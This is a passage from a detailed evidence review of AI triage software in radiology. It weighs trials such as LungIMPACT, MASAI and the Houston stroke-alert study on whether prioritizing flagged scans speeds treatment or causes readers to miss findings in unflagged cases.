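A report affects a patient's treatment only when someone acts on it. When a head CT shows a bleed, the radiologist phones the emergency department, and a doctor there reverses the patient's blood thinner or calls a neurosurgeon. More steps follow when a family doctor requests a chest X-ray and it shows a possible lung cancer. Someone has to tell the patient and book a CT, and then the patient needs a clinic appointment and specialists have to discuss the case before treatment can start.

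A faster report speeds up a patient's care only if the next step can also start sooner. A phone call usually can, but a CT often has to wait for a scanner slot, so a report that arrives on Monday evening instead of Tuesday morning may lead to the same appointment. Sometimes the next step has already happened, as when neurosurgeons act without waiting for the report.

Most studies of AI triage don't measure what happens after the report, including most of those that found shorter report turnaround for brain bleeds and lung clots. The Basel embolism study also measured time to treatment, but its reports weren't significantly faster with AI, so it can't show what effect a faster report would have had.

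### The LungIMPACT trial

The best evidence on the later steps comes from LungIMPACT, an English trial of chest X-rays that Woznitza and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* on March 24, 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, the trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024 at five National Health Service hospital trusts and used Qure.ai's qXR software.

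Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) describe the trial's design in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The researchers switched prioritization on for five randomly chosen weekdays in each fortnight. On those days, the software alerted staff to X-rays with suspicious findings so that a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer trained to interpret images) could read them immediately. On the other days, staff read X-rays in the usual order.

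In the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the researchers hoped that patients might wait in the department while staff checked the result, and that those with a suspicious X-ray could have a CT the same day if a slot was free. According to the entry, staff in both groups had the software's findings when they wrote the report, and the groups differed only in the timing of the alert.

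The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 from days with prioritization and 47,339 from days without. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

| Median time to | With prioritization | Without prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT, if within 14 days of the X-ray | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
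| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

After the report, no difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and their cancers were at similar stages. Woznitza's team concluded that AI for chest X-rays "should not include worklist prioritization in this context".

The result is more certain for time to CT than for time to diagnosis. Allowing for chance, prioritization could have shortened the typical time to CT by at most about 7%. For time to diagnosis, the data are consistent with anything from a 17% decrease to a 16% increase, or about a week either way.

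Thirteen hours is about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even if every patient had been diagnosed 13 hours sooner, a trial of this size could not have detected the difference, so it doesn't prove that the time saved was lost before diagnosis. But the trial makes it unlikely that prioritization brought diagnosis forward by much more than a week. A gain of that size was the reason for trying to get patients a same-day CT.

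The 53-day median is also a weak measure, because many of the 13,347 CTs it covers probably had nothing to do with a suspicious X-ray. The 2,766 CTs done within 14 days are more relevant, but that cutoff could hide a benefit. If prioritization moved a patient's CT from day 20 to day 10, the CT would enter the 14-day group as one of its slower scans and could raise the median. A third measure, the wait for CTs that doctors had fast-tracked because they suspected cancer, avoids some of these problems. The median wait was six days with prioritization and seven without, again not a significant difference, according to a statement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study.

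### Where the time goes

England's national lung cancer pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. UCLH reports that only 172 patients in the whole trial had a same-day CT and 477 had one within 72 hours. CTs this fast were supposed to turn a quick report into a quick diagnosis, but they were rare with or without prioritization. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said the delays came from everything that happens after the report, not from the reporting itself.

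Stavropoulou's team conducted 34 interviews with staff at the trial's hospitals and heard two reasons why a faster report might not help. One department had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT before the software arrived, so it had little to gain. Another had no spare CT capacity. A radiologist there compared the problem to squeezing a balloon, because scanning flagged patients at once would only delay someone else's scan.

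An earlier trial without AI paired faster X-ray reports with same-day CT. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, studied 8,682 X-rays requested by family doctors at one London hospital between June 2017 and August 2018. They randomly assigned half-day sessions to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer was meant to report the X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate sessions and 63 days in the standard sessions (p = 0.03).

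The standard reports in that trial were already fast, with a median turnaround of one hour. Immediate reporting cut this to zero (the hospital recorded whole hours). Reporting about an hour sooner was associated with diagnosis 31 days sooner in London, while reporting 13 hours sooner in LungIMPACT was associated with no detectable change. Saving an hour on the report can't plausibly account for a month. The offer of a CT while the patient was still in the building is a much better explanation, and the London researchers also credit rapid progress to CT.

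The London result is tentative because it comes from 49 cancers at one hospital, and because the researchers replaced time to treatment with time to diagnosis as the main outcome, having found the date of diagnosis easier to define. The 31-day gain may well shrink in a larger trial. But a nearby hospital with standard reporting also had a median of 63 days, which suggests that the comparison group was not unusually slow.

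AuntMinnie reports that the LungIMPACT researchers now recommend a similar arrangement with AI. If the software flags an X-ray and a person immediately confirms the finding, the hospital would start a set of follow-up tests without waiting for separate referrals. The hospital would still need enough scanner slots and staff to do the tests.

### The unfinished Glasgow study

RADICAL, a study in Glasgow, tried something similar, using the same software on 87,000 chest X-rays at nine hospitals. The hospitals introduced it in three groups, two months apart. Veeva's copy of the trial registration, *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung*, lists the main outcome as the time from the X-ray to a decision on whether to recommend a CT.

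SHTG (2024), which assesses health technologies for Scotland's health service, judged the existing evidence on time to treatment inconclusive and expected data from Glasgow after April 2025. The Glasgow researchers do not appear to have published their outcome results yet. *The RADICAL Study* (University of Glasgow) lists one published protocol paper, one paper in press and four still being written, and gives no figures for time to CT or cancer stage. In June 2026, Steel and colleagues wrote that the software's technical performance and rate of missed cases would appear in a separate paper. The only results so far come from their interviews, in which staff said that patients with suspicious X-rays were getting a CT within days.

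Even good results from Glasgow would be hard to attribute to the order of the list. Katriona Brooksbank, the health board's regional head of innovation, said the hospitals had also changed how they arranged CTs during the study, Futurescot reported. Previously, they wrote to the family doctor, and arranging a CT could take a couple of weeks. During the study, staff phoned patients directly, and some had their CT the same day. Given the London trial, the phone calls could account for most of any improvement. Brooksbank also said the health board had not yet adopted AI at scale because of infrastructure and organizational problems.

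### Cancers that only the software flagged

LungIMPACT also compared the software with the human reports. The two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found something that needed action in 6,750 of them, just under a quarter.

Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software flagged as abnormal but the report did not. Their median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 106 days, according to UCLH. The median was 38 days when the software and the report both classed the X-ray as abnormal, and 177 days when both classed it as normal.

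A better reading order would not have helped the 53 patients. Radiologists and radiographers could see the software's findings on every day of the trial, so in these cases they either overlooked the flag or disagreed with it. Those decisions don't fully explain the gap between 38 and 106 days, because cancers that a reader passes over are often small or faint, and doctors would probably have taken longer to confirm some of them anyway. In other cases, the software may have flagged something on the X-ray other than the cancer.

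Acting on every such flag would also take a lot of work, since the 53 cancers amount to fewer than two in every 1,000 disagreements. But the potential benefit is considerable, because these patients were almost a tenth of everyone with lung cancer in the trial, and some might have been diagnosed at an earlier stage.

*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, roughly one in 2,400. For lung cancer, the software may be more useful as a second reader than for sorting the worklist.

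### Why the trial does not settle the question for emergencies

Both groups in LungIMPACT had the software's findings, so the trial measured only the effect of an earlier alert. This makes it an unusually clean test of prioritization, but it can't show whether hospitals with the software find more cancers than hospitals without it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know both the effect of earlier alerts and the effect on cancer detection.

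The trial also excluded X-rays of inpatients and emergency patients. Lung cancer usually develops over months, so half a day matters little, while a brain bleed can grow within hours. Someone with a bleed is also usually in the hospital already, where a doctor can start treatment without an appointment. A faster report could therefore help emergency patients even though it did not help the patients in LungIMPACT, but the evidence that it does comes from studies with much weaker designs.

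### Deaths after brain bleeds in Tel Aviv

Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, compared emergency patients with brain bleeds at Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, in 2017 and 2019, before and after the hospital introduced an Aidoc hemorrhage tool. Radiologists had previously read scans in the order they arrived. The tool sent notifications of suspected bleeds to their workstations so that they could read those scans sooner.

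The paper reports that deaths within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%, and deaths within 120 days from 31.8% to 21.7%. Average disability at discharge fell from 3.17 to 2.84 on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Deaths did not fall among patients with heart attacks or among those with strokes caused by a blocked artery, two conditions the tool doesn't screen for. This makes it less likely that a general improvement in the hospital's care explains the results.

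But the published 30-day death rates exclude patients who survived 30 days and died later. The researchers collected data until May 1, 2020, so the 2017 patients had more than two years in which to die and be excluded, while some of the 2019 patients had only four months. The exclusions therefore inflated the earlier death rate much more than the later one. The paper reports enough counts to recalculate the rates with these patients included.

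| | 2017, before the tool | 2019, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 289 | 298 |
| Died within 30 days | 63 | 48 |
| Died later and left out | 61 | 23 |
| 30-day death rate, as published | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| 30-day death rate, all patients | 21.8% | 16.1% |

With everyone included, the fall shrinks from about ten percentage points to less than six, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The 120-day rates become 26.6% and 21.1%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The change in disability does not depend on the exclusions, but it is small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044).

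It is also unclear how the tool could have saved so many lives. Scan turnaround time fell by only about 13%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Kotovich and colleagues suggest that patients on blood thinners or antiplatelet drugs gained the most from earlier treatment, and deaths fell furthest in that group. But the share of bleed patients taking such drugs also fell, from 41.8% to 28.8%, and it fell even more among the stroke and heart attack patients. So either prescribing or record-keeping changed between the two years, which makes the groups harder to compare. Kotovich and colleagues describe their result as a correlation that a randomized trial would have to confirm.

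### Shorter stays for patients without a bleed

Length of stay is a less direct measure of whether care has improved, but hospitals record it for every patient. Davis, Rao and colleagues (2020) used it in *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* to study a US health system that began marking head CTs that showed a probable bleed in January 2018. They compared about 25,000 emergency and inpatient cases from the six months before the change with a similar number from the six months after.

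| | Before | After | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report turnaround, all cases | 75 minutes | 69 minutes | < 0.001 |
| Emergency stay, no bleed | 471 minutes | 425 minutes | < 0.001 |
| Emergency stay, bleed | 527 minutes | 491 minutes | 0.456 |
| Inpatient stay, no bleed | 18.4 days | 15.8 days | 0.001 |
| Inpatient stay, bleed | 18.1 days | 15.8 days | 0.02 |

Stays shortened slightly more for patients without a bleed than for patients with one, both in the emergency department and on the wards. If faster reading of flagged scans had been the cause, patients with a bleed should have gained the most. Getting a report six minutes sooner also can't by itself shorten a hospital stay by two and a half days.

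An unflagged scan might have reassured doctors, which could explain part of the 46 minutes saved in the emergency department. But the study compared July to December with the following January to June, so the season or other changes in how the hospitals discharged patients may also have affected the result. The study found no clear benefit for emergency department patients with a bleed, the group the tool was meant to help.

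Studies of this size are unlikely to detect a realistic benefit in any case. If faster reading cut deaths after a brain bleed from 20% to 18%, that would be a major success for a change in reading order. A trial would need about 6,000 patients with a bleed in each group, roughly 20 times as many as in the Tel Aviv study, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If a small study reports a large fall in deaths, chance or a difference between the groups is therefore a more likely explanation than the software.

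### Alerts sent straight to the stroke team

The strongest evidence of faster emergency treatment comes from a trial of phone alerts that did not involve the reading list. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports on the use of Viz.AI software at four stroke centers in the Houston area from January 2021 to February 2022. When the software detected a blocked major artery in the brain, it sent an alert to the phones of the whole treating team, who could view the images and message each other in the same app. On average, the result was ready less than five minutes after the scan.

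The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals switch to the new system one at a time. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. During the changeover, some hospitals had the alerts and others did not, so the researchers could separate the software's effect from a general trend better than in a simple before-and-after study.

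The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot through a tube that doctors usually insert at the groin. With the alerts, the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of about 100 minutes. Nearly all of the gain came after the first CT started. The time to a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors can give without waiting for anyone to find the blocked artery, did not change significantly. If the hospitals had simply become faster at everything, patients would probably have received the drug sooner as well.

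It is less clear whether the 11 minutes helped patients. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate was compatible with considerable benefit or harm. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues thought the trial was too small to detect the effect of an 11-minute gain on disability. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain. Fewer of the patients treated with the alerts had a blocked internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death, but the researchers say the reason for the fall is not immediately clear.

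Later reports also found shorter treatment times, though their designs are weaker. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 thrombectomy patients treated before one hospital introduced the Viz.AI software with 138 treated afterwards, and found that the time from arrival to procedure was shorter in the later group. One of the six authors works for Viz.AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a 2023 before-and-after study by Field and colleagues in which this time fell by 15 minutes and transfers from smaller hospitals to the main stroke center took 37 minutes less.

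It is unclear from the Houston trial how much of the gain came from detecting the blockage sooner. The team also got a shared message thread, so the people preparing the procedure room, the anesthetic and the transport could start at the same time instead of waiting for one another. They also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded, which the researchers suggest may have sped them up too. An AI triage tool that only moves a scan up the radiologist's list provides neither the shared thread nor this visibility, and the radiologist still has to open the scan, reach a diagnosis and find the right person to call.

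## Whether findings are missed more often in cases moved down the list

A lower place on the list usually delays a patient's diagnosis by minutes or hours, but a missed finding can delay it far longer. In the LungIMPACT trial, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days for patients whose cancer was neither flagged by the software nor mentioned in the report. Active reordering would therefore do more harm if radiologists were also less accurate when reading the cases it moves down.

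Findings might be missed more often in cases moved down the list for three reasons. Few unflagged cases contain the disease the AI looks for, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The lack of a flag may reassure the radiologist. The radiologist may also be more tired by the time the case comes up.

### Rare findings are easier to miss

In the queueing example, a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89% leaves 806 of 1,000 exams unflagged, and only five of those are from patients with the disease. The prevalence therefore falls from 10% on the whole list to about 0.6% among unflagged exams, and rises to 49% among the 194 flagged ones.

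When a tool is less sensitive, more of the scans it leaves unflagged contain disease. At Emory, 14 of 899 unflagged chest CTs (1.6%) contained a clot. Such percentages count only the condition the tool is designed to detect, so an unflagged head CT can still show a tumor or a stroke.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives prevalence rates well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks. The unflagged part of an emergency list therefore becomes much like a screening list for the one disease the tool looks for.

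People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target in a series of images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). The same paper cites studies that found lower detection rates for lung clots and wrist fractures when prevalence was lower.

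Researchers explain the effect in several ways. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) describes it mostly as a change of criterion, in which people want stronger evidence before they report a target. They also give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) replicated the effect and attributes most of the misses to mind wandering. A radiologist could deliberately search for longer, but would find it harder to keep their mind from wandering.

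*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening work of a large academic hospital. They added them slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

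The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory (p < 0.005). Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), as a change of criterion would predict, but that difference could be due to chance.

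The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, which may have made them search harder or report more freely. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a real patient is involved. They considered a cleaner experiment impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

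Other studies have found no loss of accuracy. In a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Evans's team discusses, prevalence did not change how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases overall. But a 2008 reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings shifted with prevalence. Both results can be true because a reader whose skill is unchanged can still miss more cases by demanding stronger evidence. *Hip fracture or not?* (2023) found this pattern in experts, who reported fractures more readily when fractures were common but were no better at telling broken hips from intact ones.

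*Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2016) summarizes eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays in which expecting more disease made readers look for longer but not more accurately. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Reed and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, each with 22 experienced radiologists. Half of the 30 X-rays were always abnormal, but the researchers told the readers that the share was 30%, 50% or 73%. Readers spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal X-ray at the lowest stated share and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest. A flag also indicates how likely disease is, so it could plausibly change reading time in the same way. However, the stated shares were all far above 0.6%.

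Readers may also need to learn that a target is rare before they change their behavior. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), neither experts nor novices adjusted their criterion to the prevalence of abnormal blood cells unless they received feedback on their answers. Emergency radiologists often don't find out whether a scan they called normal was normal, which might weaken the effect of prevalence in practice.

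### Fewer misses overall, more among the unflagged

Sorting cases could reduce the total number of misses even if the prevalence effect is as strong in hospitals as in the laboratory. The table shows how many findings would be missed in the example's 1,000 exams at the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, using the rate for the closest prevalence tested.

| | Exams | With the disease | Prevalence | Laboratory miss rate | Expected misses |
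|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 16% | 16 |
| Flagged cases | 194 | 95 | 49% | 7% | 6.7 |
| Unflagged cases | 806 | 5 | 0.6% | 30% | 1.5 |

Readers would miss about eight diseased cases on the sorted list, half as many as on the unsorted one. But each of the five unflagged patients with the disease would be almost twice as likely to have it missed, and these patients already wait the longest. A hospital that tracked only its overall miss rate would see an improvement and could easily overlook the higher risk to these five.

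The miss rates are only illustrative, since they come from volunteers looking at artificial images. The real miss rate for unflagged patients could be higher, because cases the software misses are often hard for people too.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists experience flagged and unflagged cases as two separate groups. On a short list, flagged cases arrive one at a time and the radiologist reads them between unflagged ones, so the disease is still present in about one exam in ten. The groups separate when the radiologist can see the flags or when the software sorts a long backlog. A visible flag may therefore matter more than the reading order, and if so, passive notification carries the same risk. The risk was probably smaller at Geisinger, where the software reordered the list without the radiologists' knowledge.

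### When the software finds nothing

The lack of a flag could also influence a radiologist directly. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis, calculates that fewer than 2% of unflagged head CTs in typical emergency departments contain a bleed, and argues that this supports "confident deprioritization". The figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because in a department where 2% of all scans show a bleed, software that never flagged anything would also have bleeds in only 2% of its unflagged scans.

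Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested what happens when software wrongly labels an image normal. Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up, but they believed the results came from real software. The researchers labeled four of the cancers "Normal".

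The analysis covered five of the radiologists, because the sixth had doubted the cover story. Without AI, they missed these four cancers in 2.7% of readings. With the false label, they missed them in 33.0% of readings if they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% if they believed it would not. The rate was 20.7% when the result stayed in the file and the software also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved readers effort, which left them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. US triage tools aren't allowed to mark a location, so they can't offer this protection.

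With five radiologists and four X-rays, each session had only 20 readings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The session without AI always came first. The experimenter also read each result aloud while the word "Normal" appeared on the image, which is a much stronger message than a missing flag. The experiment shows that a wrong result can mislead radiologists, but it probably overstates the effect of a triage tool.

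An older experiment more closely resembles a case with a missing flag. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the rest unmarked. Bernstein's team notes that when the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers who used it reported cancer in 21% of cases, compared with 46% for readers without it. The two groups had different readers, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

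Hospital data can show how often the software and the radiologist miss the same case:

- In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), residents missed 12 bleeds on emergency head CTs. The software flagged six of them. The six that both missed were four small subarachnoid and two subdural hemorrhages.
- In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025), the software missed 11 bleeds, nearly all of them minor, and the radiologists' reports caught every one. The reports missed one bleed, which the software had found.
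- In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026), a study at three centers, radiologists alone missed 17 clots, the software missed seven, and the two together missed two. The combined reading therefore caught at least five of the seven clots that the software had missed.

These counts are fairly reassuring, but they are small and can't show why a radiologist missed a case. The missing flag may have misled the reader, or the bleed may have been hard to see. Software often misses the least visible findings. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (2024) found that a UK teleradiology company's hemorrhage tool had missed 16 bleeds. Nine were subarachnoid, and the auditors called eight of those "small" or "tiny". They judged none of the 16 significant. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening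 cohort* (2026), the eight breast cancers that AI missed averaged 10.4 mm across, compared with 15.7 mm for all 95 cancers in the study.

Reading times give some evidence against false reassurance. In the US veterans' teleradiology program, radiologists took a median of 65 seconds longer to read scans on which the tool had missed a bleed, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. They evidently did not rush these scans just because the tool had not flagged them. But the study used the radiologists' own reports to decide which scans showed a bleed, so it covers only the bleeds they found. If a falsely reassured radiologist read a scan quickly and missed the bleed, the study would not count that scan among the tool's misses.

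Better overall accuracy does not rule out harm to unflagged patients either. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya and colleagues, 2025), radiologists with AI assistance missed significantly fewer clinically important bleeds, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*. But a large gain on flagged scans can outweigh a smaller loss on the rest in the overall result, as in the table above.

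### Errors later in a reading session

A tired radiologist might make more mistakes, but most unflagged cases aren't delayed long enough for this to matter. In the queueing example, with a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, unflagged cases wait nine minutes longer on average, which is too little time for anyone to become much more tired. Fatigue could matter on long lists, where a case might be pushed from the start of a shift to the end, although it might also be pushed into the next shift and get a fresh reader.

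The largest studies of accuracy over time come from breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined how 360 specialists in England read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The researchers counted cancers found at screening and those found through symptoms in the next three years to estimate how many the readers had missed.

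Sensitivity did not fall as readers went through up to 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. The share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, with fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The result held when two readers went through the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, so it was not caused by differences in risk between women whose mammograms came earlier and later.

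The same paper describes a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 mammograms in a session, detection fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, about 5%, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries may have become more reluctant to recall women as they went on, and that this caused more missed cancers in Norway because readers there were already recalling fewer borderline cases.

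Unlike the English readers, who looked at one type of exam, set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, emergency radiologists switch between many types of exam, often at night, and can't put off urgent ones. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (2024), a review, cites estimates that doubling the reading speed raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%, and that interruptions can come every 4 to 12 minutes. If radiologists speed up toward the end of a busy shift, they could miss more findings in cases at the bottom of the list even if fatigue alone had no effect.

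### The English trial of reading order

The 2024 analysis used data from *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), the main randomized test of reading order in radiology. In England, two people read each screening mammogram, and both usually go through a batch in the same order. If their attention fades during the batch, both will be least alert for the same women. If one of them reverses the order, each should be more alert for the mammograms the other reads last.

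The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centers, between December 2012 and November 2014, and included 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. A computer randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to go through it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.87% of women when they used the same order and 0.88% when they used opposite orders, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The rates of recall and of disagreement between readers did not differ significantly either.

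The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. This is strong evidence that a woman's place in a short batch makes little difference to whether two readers find her cancer.

The mammogram trial is weaker evidence about AI triage. A typical batch held 35 women and took well under an hour to read, and the trial reversed the order without sorting the women by risk. Cancer was therefore equally rare at both ends of the batch, and readers couldn't take a woman's position as a sign that software considered her low risk. The trial can't show how accurately radiologists read the end of a list when they know it contains hardly any disease. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* also cautions that the findings apply only to programs with two readers,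 and emergency patients often have just one.

### Breast screening with fewer readers for low-risk exams

A Swedish trial called MASAI did give readers that knowledge. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The software scored each AI-group mammogram from 1 to 10. The 7.2% with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

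Radiologists in the AI group could see the scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they wanted to create a "beneficial bias". Knowing how common cancer was in each risk group should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This relies on the prevalence effect, which could also lead radiologists who expect to find nothing in a low-risk mammogram to miss more of the few cancers there.

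Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms. These figures don't show how many cancers radiologists missed, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due or within two years.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without AI, or about 82 and 93 cases. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with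 AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

In the MASAI trial, reading most mammograms once instead of twice, with the reader aware that the software had rated them low-risk, did not produce a large rise in missed cancers. This is the best evidence against the fear that AI sorting makes readers careless. But the trial changed the number of readers and also introduced visible risk scores and marks on suspicious areas. Extra cancers found with the help of the marks could conceal extra misses among the low-risk mammograms, which had no marks.

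The researchers are still examining this. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said her team was running the same software on the standard group's mammograms (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, 2026). The team can then compare how well radiologists read low-risk mammograms with and without the AI scores, which would test false reassurance far more directly than the overall result.

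Other screening studies suggest that MASAI's gains may be unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis of more than a million exams, found nearly the same cancer detection with AI as with two human readers (a ratio of 1.01). In studies that used AI for triage, the ratio ranged from 0.95 to 1.20, and MASAI's was the highest.

A Spanish trial went further and had no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, about two-thirds of the total. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026). A low-risk label can't falsely reassure a radiologist who never reads the exam, but any cancer in that group goes undetected until later. A simulation based on 30,724 Norwegian exams estimated that a similar approach would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found,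 according to Yao and Chae's *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).

### The missing measurement in emergency lists

No published study appears to have measured whether radiologists miss more bleeds or clots in unflagged cases after a hospital starts reordering its emergency list, or whether their accuracy on those cases depends on how far down the cases move. The evidence on prevalence comes mostly from laboratories and mammography, the evidence on false reassurance from small experiments, and the evidence on reading order from screening batches not sorted by risk.

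Most field studies of triage tools could not have detected an increase in missed findings among cases moved down the list, because they treat the radiologist's report as the truth. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the study counts the scan as normal. The Alabama hemorrhage study found no significant change in overall sensitivity, but its expert panel checked only some of the scans on which the tool and the report agreed.

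A large network could run a proper test, though it would need many scans. Suppose reordering raised the miss rate for unflagged diseased cases from 16% to 30%, as the laboratory figures suggest. A study would need about 140 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At five such cases per 1,000 exams, each group would need about 28,000 exams, with reordering in one group and not in the other. The veterans' program ran more than the combined 56,000 exams through its hemorrhage tool in 14 months. Checking the exams would be harder than collecting them, because experts who had not seen the first report would have to reread some 45,000 unflagged exams to find the few cases that both the tool and the radiologist had missed.

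## Whether clinicians follow the order of a queue

Moving an exam to the top of a reading list saves time only if a radiologist opens it next. In the FDA's queueing model, radiologists always read flagged exams first, but in practice some lists let them open any exam they like. In the one-radiologist example, with the radiologist busy 80% of the time, the tool saves diseased patients an average of 35.8 minutes. If the radiologist ignored one flag in five at random and read those exams in their usual turn, the saving would fall to about 28 minutes by the same formulas. It would fall further if radiologists were especially likely to put off the kinds of exam that the tool flags.

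### Radiologists who chose their own order

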